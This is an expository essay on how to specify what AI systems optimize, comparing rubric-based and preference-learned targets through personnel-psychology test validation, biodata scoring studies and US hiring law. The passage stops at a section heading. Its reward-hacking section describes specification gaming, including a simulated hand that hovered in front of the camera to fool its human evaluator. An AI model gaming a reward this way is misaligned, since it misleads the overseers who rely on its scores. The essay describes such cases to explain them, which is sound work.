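# Theory-first and outcome-learned targets: how to specify what an AI system should optimize

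## Two ways to decide what a system should optimize

Training an AI system means adjusting it to raise some number, such as the share of cases it predicts correctly or the score a grader gives its answers. This number is the system's *target*. The designers care about something else, which they hope will rise along with the target, such as the competence of the people a company hires, how well a hospital finds the patients who most need care, or whether an answer helps the person who asked. Social scientists call a quality that people care about but cannot observe directly a *construct*. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the examples of temperature, which a thermometer measures, and mathematical ability, which a maths exam measures. People worry more about whether exams measure what they are meant to than about whether thermometers do, and most targets in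 AI are more like exams.

Designers can get from a construct to a target in two broad ways. They can write down a definition of the construct, break it into parts and derive the target from those parts, which gives a *theory-first* target. The theory can be as simple as a page of definitions by someone who knows the work. Or they can collect records of what happened, or of what people chose, and fit the target to those records, which gives an *outcome-learned* target. A hospital looking for its neediest patients can define need by their illnesses, or it can use past spending as a proxy. A company training a chatbot can list what a good answer contains, or it can ask people to choose between pairs of answers, many thousands of times, and train a model to predict their choices.

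### Contamination and deficiency

Personnel psychologists ran into the difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. They build tests that predict how well people will do a job, and they call the outcome a test should predict the *criterion*. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US military could measure job performance, warns of two faults in any criterion: *contamination*, when the measure counts something outside the construct it is meant to capture, and *deficiency*, when it leaves out part of that construct.

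One measure can be both contaminated and deficient. The military had long judged its aptitude tests by how well they predicted grades in training. Those grades came largely from written tests, so they probably depended on verbal ability more than the job does (contamination), and they could miss skill in handling equipment, which may be crucial to the job (deficiency). Targets for AI systems have the same problems. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that measures "employee quality" by a person's average salary over the last three years. Existing pay gaps by gender and race would then count as differences in quality.

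Psychologists cannot check the measure directly against the real thing, because the real thing is not available. In 1949 the psychologist Thorndike called it the "ultimate criterion", meaning the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. The National Research Council treats it as an abstraction that every usable measure only approximates. Psychologists therefore rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. Deficiency is the harder fault to look for. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* points out that what a measure leaves out includes the parts of the construct that nobody thought of.

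### Three choices inside one target

To specify a target, designers must decide which outcome or judgment counts as good, which facts about each case (the features) enter the calculation, and how much weight each feature gets. They can make each of these three decisions by theory or by data, and they need not make all three the same way.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff. Personability is hard to specify and harder to measure, so the employer may settle for sales figures and define a "good" employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. The employer chooses the features separately, and could still base them on a theory of what makes people good at selling. The weights are also a separate choice. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes distinguishes two kinds of model that can use the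 same features. "Proper" models have weights fitted statistically to best predict some criterion, while "improper" models have weights that a person sets by intuition or makes equal.

Most real targets combine the two approaches. One example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) reports that its features draw on criminological theories and cover criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. A regression model combines these features to predict whether police records will show a new arrest within two years. That outcome misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests as crimes, and theory about the features cannot correct these errors. The theory may also have added little accuracy, since Hardt and Recht report that the COMPAS features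 predict reoffending no better than age, gender and past criminal activity do.

A test for Marine Corps riflemen that the National Research Council describes is nearer the theory-first end. The outcome is performance of the job's own tasks, and the features are scores on those tasks. The definition of the total score fixes the weights at 60 percent for a core of basic infantry duties, 25 percent for live rifle fire, and 15 percent for harder versions of two core tasks. Language model training has also moved toward mixtures of the two approaches. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that developers of models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 combine scores from written rubrics with models learned from human preferences.

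In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they had chosen what to predict. Their accounts show how mixtures of the two approaches can arise. The textbook procedure is to define the construct, design a measure, and then collect the data. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had, tried a target, reconsidered it, and then swapped it for another outcome or combined several. They cared about validity, meaning whether the target captured the construct, but they compromised on it more readily than on predictive accuracy, for which several had a fixed cutoff. Validity is easier to compromise under time pressure because, unlike accuracy, it isn't measured by a single number.

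The same interviews show how an explicit target can have no theory behind it. One participant, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that cutoff. The target is precise, but it rests on no account of what a good student is. The distinction between explicit targets and theory-backed ones matters more now that language models can produce a list of requirements on request. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), which is about measurement in economics, argues that AI can draft rubrics and measure what follows from them, but cannot determine which version answers the research question. That choice still requires a definition and someone who knows the setting.

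### An example with three answers

An invented case makes the two faults easy to compare. An assistant can give one of three answers, P, Q or R, each scored for accuracy, completeness and flattery of the user. Because the case is invented, we can stipulate that an answer's true worth is its accuracy plus its completeness.

Designers try two targets. They fit the first to records of users' approval and get 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × completeness + 0.8 × flattery. The second is a *rubric* (a written list of requirements) whose only entry is completeness.

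| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Flattery | True worth | Approval target | Completeness rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 8.3 | 7 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 10.8 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 6.8 | 9 |

P is the best answer, but neither target selects it. Contamination leads approval to select Q, and deficiency leads the rubric to select R. Each of those answers is worth 3 points less than P. An assistant that picked at random would average 13 points, so here both targets do worse than random choice.

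The losses are equal, but fixing each target requires different information. More approval data will not help the first target, because users really do like the flattery and a larger sample would only estimate the 0.8 more precisely. The designers need a separate measurement of flattery and a reason to believe that flattery is no part of worth. That reason cannot come from the approval records, where flattery looks like the best quality an answer can have. Once the designers have both, they can remove the flattery term, which changes the scores to 7.5, 6 and 6 and ranks P first.

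To fix the rubric, someone has to notice that accuracy is missing and then find a way to measure it, which may take much more work than checking whether an answer covers every point. Nothing in the rubric's scores suggests the omission, since R gets a 9 despite its errors. The approval records do suggest it, because the fit gives accuracy as much weight as completeness. With accuracy added, the scores are 15, 12 and 12. Records of outcomes can therefore show what a definition has left out, but not what belongs in it, since the same fit gives flattery even more weight.

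The rubric is explicit but not derived from theory, since an author who had started from the definition of worth would have included an entry for accuracy. Its failure therefore doesn't by itself count against theory. But definitions of helpfulness or need are not sums of two terms, and even a careful author can leave out part of one.

### What pressure does to a flawed target

With three answers to choose from, the system can lose at most 3 points. A system that composes its own answers has no such limit, and modern systems learn to compose answers through *reinforcement learning*. The system tries something (for a language model, a response), receives a number called the *reward*, and shifts toward whatever brought a higher reward. The reward may come from a program that runs tests, from a *preference reward model* trained on human choices between responses, or from a *judge model*, a language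 model that decides whether a response meets a written requirement or how good it is. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all these sources reduce a many-sided human aim to a simple score, so a sound response and a hollow one can score the same.

*Optimization pressure* is how hard training or selection pushes the target up. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. In the three-answer example, if a system can trade accuracy for flattery, each point it moves raises approval by 0.3 points and lowers worth by 1 point.

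In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which several valued qualities compete for limited resources and the target includes only some of them. They prove that if optimization converges, every omitted quality ends up at its minimum. Their example is a recommender system with four qualities (ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being) whose squares can sum to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement can raise those two to about 7.1 each, but the other two fall to zero if that is their minimum, and the total drops to about 14.

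Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on learned targets. They trained smaller reward models on the choices of a large one, which stood in for human judgment. As they optimized against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in that score follows d(α − βd), where d measures how far behavior has moved from its starting point and α and β are constants fitted to each case. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Optimizing further makes the system worse than it was at the start.

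More data raises the limit on achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that this gain grows roughly with the square root of either the pressure applied or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the target, whichever is smaller. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 percent. Applying more pressure than the data support brings no further gain and risks a loss.

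The resulting failures have two common names in the literature. *Specification gaming* is doing well on the target as written while failing its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The robot was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming that a system learns in training, where the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term more strictly, only for systems that end up worse, by the true measure, than the behavior they started from. In its example, self-driving cars trained to raise average traffic speed block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely.

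### What "safer" means

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a target hackable if it ranks any two behaviors in the opposite order from their true worth. Suppose a robot has three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. When all possible behaviors count, including randomized ones, a target is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as true worth does, or if one of the two measures gives every behavior the same score. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is strict, since a hackable target may do no harm if nobody optimizes it very far.

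Safety is therefore a matter of degree. One target is safer than another if it loses less true value when a system optimizes it hard, or if people find its errors sooner. A target can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, as two cases from Krakovna and colleagues show. The Lego robot's reward was badly written, but anyone who watches the robot sees the trick at once. In the other case, a simulated hand was trained from human feedback to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The reward came from the evaluator's judgment, so the reward record looked fine, and exposing the trick took another view of the scene.

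Early discovery matters so much because designers can change a target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model, every fixed incomplete target eventually does harm, but a person who keeps revising the target as conditions change can end up better off. To make these revisions, the person needs to know the current level of every quality they value, including those the target leaves out.

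## How personnel psychologists define and validate an employment test

Personnel psychologists have been building employment tests for more than a century, and their standard procedure is the most developed example of a theory-first target. They write down what a job requires before writing any questions, and later compare people's test scores with records of their job performance. This section follows an invented company that hires call-centre agents.

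### From the job to the test

The psychologist starts with a *job analysis*, a systematic study of what people in the job do. She listens to calls, interviews agents and supervisors, and asks them to describe calls that an agent handled unusually well or badly. She then lists the job's tasks, such as working out what is wrong, explaining a disputed charge or calming an angry caller. Experienced agents rate how often each task comes up and how much damage a mistake does.

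The psychologist then defines the knowledge and skills behind those tasks specifically enough to test them. For example, she defines "diagnosing a problem" as asking questions that separate the likely causes and not offering a fix before knowing which cause applies. "Good with people" would be too vague. She also decides what to leave out. If the company teaches its billing software in the first two weeks, a test of that software would favor applicants from companies that use it, but their advantage would soon disappear.

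She writes the test content only after this. Choosing the test's format is separate from choosing what it measures. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) makes this distinction for newer kinds of test. Video interviews and online games can each measure many different constructs, so it makes no sense to call a technology valid in general. The call-centre test might combine written questions about call transcripts with a ten-minute simulated call that trained raters score against a rubric.

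The rubric has to specify how to score what an applicant leaves out. An applicant who never mentions checking the caller's account may still know that an agent should. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) builds automated interview scoring around the difference between not mentioning a practice and not knowing it. The design covers customer support with four competencies and three rubric items for each. Clear evidence of bad practice on any item counts against the applicant, good evidence on all three items moves the applicant forward, and anything else defers the decision. On a final set of 216 artificial answers, the full system disagreed with the reference judgments in 3.8 percent of the cases it decided. Those judgments came from the same kind of rubric, with AI help, so the figure measures how consistently the system applies a rubric, not whether the rubric picks good agents.

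Before anyone takes the test, a panel of people who know the job reviews it. Each panelist judges whether the skill behind a question is essential to the job. In 1975 the psychologist Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarize their answers, the *content validity ratio*:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

*Calculating CVR* defines n as the number of panelists who call the item essential and N as the number who rated it. If nine out of ten call it essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. An even split gives 0, and three out of ten gives −0.4. For ten panelists, Lawshe's cutoff was 0.62, which requires at least nine "essential" votes. If ten panelists voted at random with even odds, eight or more would call the item essential about 5 percent of the time, but nine or more would do so only about 1 percent of the time.

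The ratio applies only to questions that someone has written. If nobody wrote one about calming angry callers, every question could score 0.8 and the test would still be deficient. The psychologist therefore also asks the panel to check that each part of the definition has enough questions.

The psychologists then pilot the test with a small group of current agents. The pilot helps them find questions that nearly everyone gets right and questions that people read in two ways. It also gives them a first estimate of *reliability*, which is how consistent the scores are. They check whether two raters who hear the same simulated call give it similar scores, and whether people who take the test twice get similar results.

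### Evidence about what the scores mean

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what developers should investigate about a test before publishing it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the committee's four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. They grouped the first two because both compare a test with a criterion. Psychologists still commonly sort evidence of validity into the resulting three groups.

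*Content evidence* shows that the test represents the job. The call-centre company already has some, from the job analysis and the panel.

*Criterion-related evidence* comes from outcomes. In the usual study, as Cronbach and Meehl describe it, the investigator gives people the test, separately measures the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. (A correlation of 0 means the two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they rise together along a straight line.) In a predictive study, the company tests applicants, ideally hires without looking at the scores, and measures performance months later. In a concurrent study, the company tests its current agents. This is much quicker, but current agents have less reason to try hard than applicants do, and some of the worst agents have already left.

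Suppose the company tests 200 agents and finds a correlation of 0.25 with their supervisors' ratings. Given sampling error alone, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.38. With 50 agents, the range would be about −0.03 to 0.49, so the company could not rule out that the test fails to predict the ratings at all.

The ratings are noisy too. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) put the average reliability of a single supervisor's rating of overall performance at 0.52, judging by how well two supervisors agree about the same employee. Random error of this kind hides part of the relationship between test and performance. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

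0.25 / √0.52 ≈ 0.25 / 0.72 ≈ 0.35

The result estimates how well the test would predict ratings that had no random error. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that about 61 percent of the people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half in job performance, compared with 50 percent by chance.

This correction accounts only for disagreement between supervisors. If they all favor agents who are pleasant to chat with, the formula will count that shared bias as part of true performance.

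*Construct evidence* concerns whether the scores reflect the quality that the psychologist defined. Cronbach and Meehl thought it necessary whenever no criterion or body of content fully defines that quality, which is the case for nearly every job. Their method was to write down a theory of how the construct relates to other things, which they called a *nomological network*, and then test its predictions. Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network* that "nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful". In the call centre, the theory might be that agents who diagnose problems well get fewer repeat calls about the same fault, and that typing speed has little to do with it. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the design of the study could be at fault.

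Campbell and Fiske (1959) made part of this a routine check. The psychologist measures at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. Scores for the same construct should agree across methods, and this agreement is *convergent* evidence. Scores for different constructs should agree less, even when they come from the same method, and this difference is *discriminant* evidence. The table gives invented correlations for two versions of the call-centre test.

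| Scores compared | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in writing and diagnosis on a simulated call | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Diagnosis in writing and calming callers in writing | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Diagnosis on a simulated call and calming callers on a simulated call | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Version A's scores fit the pattern expected from the definitions. Version B's scores depend more on the format than on the skill. The written scores probably reflect reading ability, and the simulated call scores probably reflect fluent speech. Fluent speech may be part of the job, so whether this counts as contamination depends on the definition. But the psychologist can spot the pattern without any record of how the agents later performed.

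Messick, writing in the 1980s and 1990s, argued that these all contribute to one judgment about whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. They are not, he argued, separate kinds of validity from which a company can choose the most convenient. He named two main threats to that judgment, deficiency, which he called "construct underrepresentation", and contamination, which he called "construct-irrelevant variance".

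The test needs maintenance after the company starts using it. If the company moves simple billing questions to a website, the remaining calls get harder and the job analysis goes out of date. Applicants also share test questions and coach one another, so average scores can rise while skill stays the same. This is a form of optimization pressure, and to detect and counter it the company has to replace questions, track pass rates for different groups and repeat the validation study.

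### The criterion problem

The company needs most of these steps because it can't measure performance well enough to simply keep whichever test predicts it best. It has only supervisors' ratings, sales figures or the number of calls an agent handles in an hour, and each of these is contaminated and deficient in its own way. Psychologists call this the *criterion problem*. Supervisors rate only the calls they happened to hear, and they like some agents more than others. Sales figures depend on the shift and the product, and they don't reflect customers who cancel a week after a hard sell. An agent can handle more calls an hour by rushing customers off the line.

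Validating tests against supervisors' ratings can be badly misleading. Suppose a supervisor's rating equals 0.8 × competence + 0.6 × likeability, where competence and likeability are uncorrelated and have the same spread. One test measures only likeability and correlates 0.5 with it. Another measures only competence and correlates 0.35 with it. The likeability test then correlates 0.30 with the rating and the competence test 0.28, so an employer who relied on these correlations would choose the test that doesn't measure competence.

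| Test | Correlation with competence | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability test | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Competence test | 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 |

The test that has nothing to do with competence does better in the validation study. Correcting for unreliable ratings would not change the ranking, because it would raise both correlations in the same proportion. To choose the right test, someone has to decide that being liked by a supervisor is not part of the job. That isn't obvious in a call centre, where the same charm may work on callers. The job analysis can help settle the question, which can't be answered from the ratings.

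The same holds when a computer builds the scoring rule. According to Tippins and colleagues, the usual check on machine-learned hiring tools is whether they predict accurately for people whose data was not used in training. If supervisors rated those people too, any flaws in the ratings affect the check as well as the training.

The expert's definition can still be wrong. Ten panelists from one company can share a mistake, and their agreement will still produce a high content validity ratio. Psychologists in general have been lax about testing their definitions. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers run the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

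Outcomes can expose such mistakes even when each record is flawed. Suppose the panel insists on typing speed, but typing speed is unrelated to ratings, repeat calls and customer complaints. Those records have different faults, so a strong effect would probably show up in at least one of them, and the panel should reconsider. The panel needs the definition to choose sensible outcomes, and the outcomes then give it some reason to keep or change the definition.

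The outcome evidence has also been wrong. For more than twenty years the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the correlation between general cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. It also lowered the estimates for work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, from 0.54 to 0.33, and for structured interviews from 0.51 to 0.42.

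The dispute concerns *range restriction*. If a company hires only high scorers, the people it can study differ little in their scores, and the correlation among them understates how well the test sorts applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upward. If applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as those of the people hired, the usual formula raises a correlation of 0.25 to about 0.36. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier summaries had applied large adjustments to whole collections of studies. Many of those studies were concurrent and tested employees whom the company had not selected with that test, so there was little restriction to correct.

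Structured interviews ranked first in the revised estimates, and job knowledge tests were close behind with a validity of 0.40. Both usually start from an analysis of the job, so their high ranking gives some support to defining the work first. That support is modest because the gaps between the leading methods are small and the estimates still rest largely on supervisors' ratings. The revision also shows that a validity figure can depend heavily on assumptions that most of its users never examine.

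### What the profession asks of AI-based tests

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, or SIOP, is the field's main professional body in the United States. It publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which covers work analysis, validity evidence, fairness and documentation. SIOP (2024) applies these standards to all selection procedures, including those that use AI, machine learning or games.

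In January 2023 SIOP added recommendations for AI-based assessments, written by a task force. Under these recommendations, a developer should show that the scores predict job performance or another relevant outcome. The scores should also reflect characteristics that the job requires, stay consistent when the same person retakes the assessment, and treat groups of applicants fairly. The developer should document each decision about how the assessment was built and scored, so that someone else can audit it. Even if a model accurately predicted ratings from an applicant's tone of voice, its developer would still need to explain what tone of voice measures and why the job requires that characteristic.

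Such an account is hard to give for much of the data that these tools collect. Tippins and colleagues contrast deliberate answers to questions with incidental data such as mouse clicks, facial movements and voice quality, which applicants may barely control. They judged that many, if not most, AI-based selection tests were poorly documented and not transparent enough, with little or no information about how developers built them or whether they improved on older methods. They also doubted that a more sophisticated algorithm would help much, because they expected data quality to matter more.

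They acknowledged why employers buy these tools. One employer told them that it received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs, which would take more than 1,000 working days to read at one minute each. A company in that position has a strong incentive to accept a quick score, and it can ignore SIOP's standards because they are professional guidance. In the United States, the legal pressure to validate has come mainly from antidiscrimination law.

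### The standing of the US Uniform Guidelines

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that such requirements can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even when the employer did not intend to discriminate, which lawyers call *disparate-impact* liability.

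In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group, the Guidelines treat its use as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. They accept content, criterion-related or construct evidence of validity. They don't require a validity study when there is no adverse impact.

The Justice Department rejected this framework on June 9, 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job. It calls the validation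 rules unlawful. To show how burdensome they are, it counts 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines label "essential" for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

Burrows (2026) takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues that any screening device should still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. She considers this question more pressing for automated tools because they can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The two sides disagree about how much proof the law may demand. A presumption that a test is related to the job determines who must produce evidence in court, but it gives an employer no information about whether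 the test works.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule that removes the Guidelines from federal personnel regulations, but federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed hiring procedures based on sound job analysis. *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a summary by the law firm NT Lakis, gives July 31 as the rule's effective date and describes the practical impact on private employers as limited.

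The EEOC's own withdrawal matters more to those employers. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and a separate proposal to end the related record-keeping requirements. The EEOC has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule had appeared by late November.

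Even a final rule would not change Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still challenge a test that has a disparate impact, and the employer would still have to prove that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but without an officially approved method for doing so. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' validation principles, and it advises employers to keep their validation records in case they do.

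## Scoring life-history questionnaires by theory or by outcomes

The psychologist in the call-centre example defined the job first and looked at outcomes later. Other psychologists have long skipped the definition and based the scoring on outcomes. Life-history questionnaires, or *biodata* forms, allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. They ask applicants about their past, such as how many hours a week they worked while at school, whether they captained a team or which courses they enjoyed. These questions have no right answers, so someone has to create a *scoring key*, which lists how many points each reply earns. Researchers can score the same completed questionnaires with several keys and see which one best predicts how people later did.

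### How psychologists build each kind of key

To build a *rational scale*, psychologists pick a construct they think the outcome depends on, such as work ethic. They define it in writing, choose or write questions that should reflect it, and decide in advance which replies count toward it. They check that people answer the questions consistently and then add up the points. Most rational keys combine several of these scales.

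Psychologists can build an *empirical key* from the answers of people whose outcomes they already know, without using constructs or explaining why an answer predicts the outcome. In the correlational method, they correlate each question with the outcome, keep the questions that pass a cutoff, and add or subtract points according to the sign of the correlation. The *vertical-percent* method scores individual replies. For example, if 30 percent of the students with the best grades say they often did homework at the kitchen table, but only 18 percent of those with the worst grades do, that reply adds a point. A reply more common among the weaker students subtracts one.

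The builders of a rational scale must guess what each reply means. Mael and Hirsch (1993), in *Rainforest Empiricism and Quasi-Rationality*, give the example of a question about having served as class president. A psychologist might count it toward dominance, although it could equally reflect charm or good grades. She must also decide in advance whether dominance is good, and it may help in one job and hurt in another. An empirical key scores replies by whether they went with success, so it avoids both guesses and can use connections that nobody foresaw. Critics call the method "dustbowl empiricism" because it does not explain why people succeeded.

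### Shrinkage

An empirical key nearly always predicts better for the people whose data were used to build it than for anyone else, because it keeps some questions that correlated with the outcome only by chance in that sample, along with those that are truly related to it. *Cross-validity* is how well the key predicts in new people, and *shrinkage* is the drop in accuracy from the first sample to the new one.

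Small samples make the problem much worse. With 100 people, a question unrelated to the outcome will show a correlation of at least 0.10, positive or negative, about a third of the time. A researcher who tried 389 such questions with 0.10 as the cutoff would keep about 125. With 1,316 people, she would usually keep none.

Researchers who use regression fit a separate weight to each question, and Wherry's formula estimates how much of the apparent accuracy is due to chance:

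adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the weighted score accounts for, n is the number of people and k is the number of questions. With an R² of 0.40 and 30 questions, the adjusted R² is about 0.14 for 100 people and about 0.39 for 1,316.

True cross-validity is lower than Wherry's formula suggests, because the formula estimates how well the best possible weights would predict in the whole population, and the researcher has only the weights that fit her sample. Browne's 1975 formula allows for this and gives a squared cross-validity below 0.05 for 100 people and about 0.37 for 1,316. Both formulas also assume that she chose the 30 questions before seeing the data. If she used the data to pick the best 30 out of 389, she should expect a larger loss of validity. The usual safeguard is to set some people aside, build the key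 without them and test it on them.

Judgment can also remove some of the noise. Mael and Hirsch give the hypothetical example of a question about how many years people played varsity chess in high school. Average performance rises with each year from none to two, dips at three and is highest at four. A strictly empirical key would give three years fewer points than two. Mael and Hirsch would treat the dip as an accident of the sample and give one, two and three years the same score. They also merged rare replies with neighboring ones, since an average from a handful of people is unreliable. They call this "rainforest empiricism". When they built keys on one entering class at the US Military Academy and tested them on the next, the keys still predicted outcomes satisfactorily.

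Expert editing may add little once the sample is fairly large. Cucina, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Empirical Keying of Personality Measures on Faking*, tested it on personality questions that 854 US law enforcement officers had answered as applicants. Two psychologists reviewed every weight in an empirical key and changed or dropped the ones that made no sense, and a panel of six then reviewed the result. The edited keys did significantly better than the unedited ones in only one of eight comparisons.

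### The comparison with 1,969 students

Reiter-Palmon and Connelly (2000), in *Item Selection Counts*, asked whether it matters which questions an empirical key has to choose from. They used the records of 1,969 first-year students at a large university in the southeastern United States, who had answered 389 questions about school, family, friends and hobbies. They randomly assigned 1,316 students to a group for building the keys and kept the other 653 for testing them. The keys had to predict three outcomes:

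- college grades, taken from university records four years later
- high-school grades, also from records
- high-school leadership, measured by eight questions from the same questionnaire

Three psychologists with at least five years' experience with biodata chose the theory-based questions. They agreed on a definition of each construct, picked questions separately and then settled on a joint list. They built seven scales for college grades, including work ethic, verbal skills, self-esteem and high-school achievement, with 71 questions in all. For high-school grades, they dropped the achievement scale because it included direct questions about those grades, which left 62 questions. The leadership scales had 76 questions.

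Reiter-Palmon and Connelly then built empirical keys from three pools of questions: the experts' choices, a random selection of about the same size, and all 389. For each pool, they used the correlational method, with a cutoff of 0.10, and the vertical-percent method, with a cutoff of 5 percentage points. This made six keys for each outcome.

Each question or reply kept in an empirical key had a weight of plus or minus one, while a regression on outcome data set the weight of each rational scale. The labels "rational" and "empirical" therefore don't describe every part of these keys, and the study mainly tests how to choose questions. The table shows how the empirical keys built from the experts' questions did among the 653 students in the test group.

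| Outcome | Compared with keys from random questions | Compared with rational scales | Compared with keys from all 389 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| College grades | Higher by 0.32 (correlational) and 0.22 (vertical percent) | Higher by about 0.10 | Similar or slightly higher |
| High-school grades | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| High-school leadership | Higher | About equal | Similar or slightly higher |

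Researchers in this field usually treat a difference of 0.10 as meaningful, so the gaps for college grades are large. The best approach for predicting grades combined theory and outcomes. Experts chose the pool of questions, and those that did not predict grades in the data were then removed. The rational scales kept those questions, which probably explains why they did worse.

The comparison with random questions overstates the value of theory, though. The experts' pool for college grades included nine questions about high school grades, and a scale made from those nine alone correlated 0.53 with college grades. A random draw of 71 questions from the full 389 would include one or two of the nine on average. Much of the experts' advantage may therefore come from knowing that good students tend to go on getting good grades, which doesn't require a psychological theory. Each outcome also had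 only one random pool, and another draw might have done better or worse.

An employer who already has a long questionnaire would not drop questions at random, so the comparison with all 389 questions is more useful to them. In that comparison, the experts' questions had little or no advantage in accuracy. But they did about as well on two outcomes with a fifth of the questions, so applicants could finish the form much sooner.

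The results for high-school grades contradicted the prediction. Keys from random questions did about as well as the rational scales, and keys from the full questionnaire did best. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly suggest that a pool of questions chosen without theory may be good enough when the outcome is measured at about the same time as the answers. But the full questionnaire may have done best because it still contained the nine questions about grades that the experts had removed from their own pool. The scale made from those questions correlated 0.74 with high-school grades, so this result is weak evidence about whether theory helps.

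The leadership results have a similar problem, because the same questionnaire supplied both the answers and the outcome. A student who likes to present himself as a leader will do so in both, and this makes every key look more accurate. Comparing the keys is still informative. The rational scales had a cross-validity about 0.11 higher than the keys from random questions, and they lost about half as much accuracy in the test group.

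Reiter-Palmon and Connelly also examined which questions a key built without theory had kept, and found that many had no understandable connection to high-school grades. An employer using such a key would struggle to tell when it had stopped working, or whether some answer was acting as a proxy for an applicant's sex or race. *Group Differences in Biographical Inventories* (Tenbrink, Speer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 43 studies and found mostly small group differences in biodata scores, with about three quarters below a fifth of a standard deviation. That result covers both kinds of scoring, so it doesn't show that the differences are small for any particular key.

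The test group came from the same class at the same university as the students used to build the keys. Testing on this group can reveal chance patterns in the first sample, but not changes over time in how answers relate to grades. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly cite advice to re-examine keys every five to ten years. They note that answers to questions about computer use might relate to grades very differently in 2000 than ten or twenty years earlier.

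### Studies that favor empirical keys

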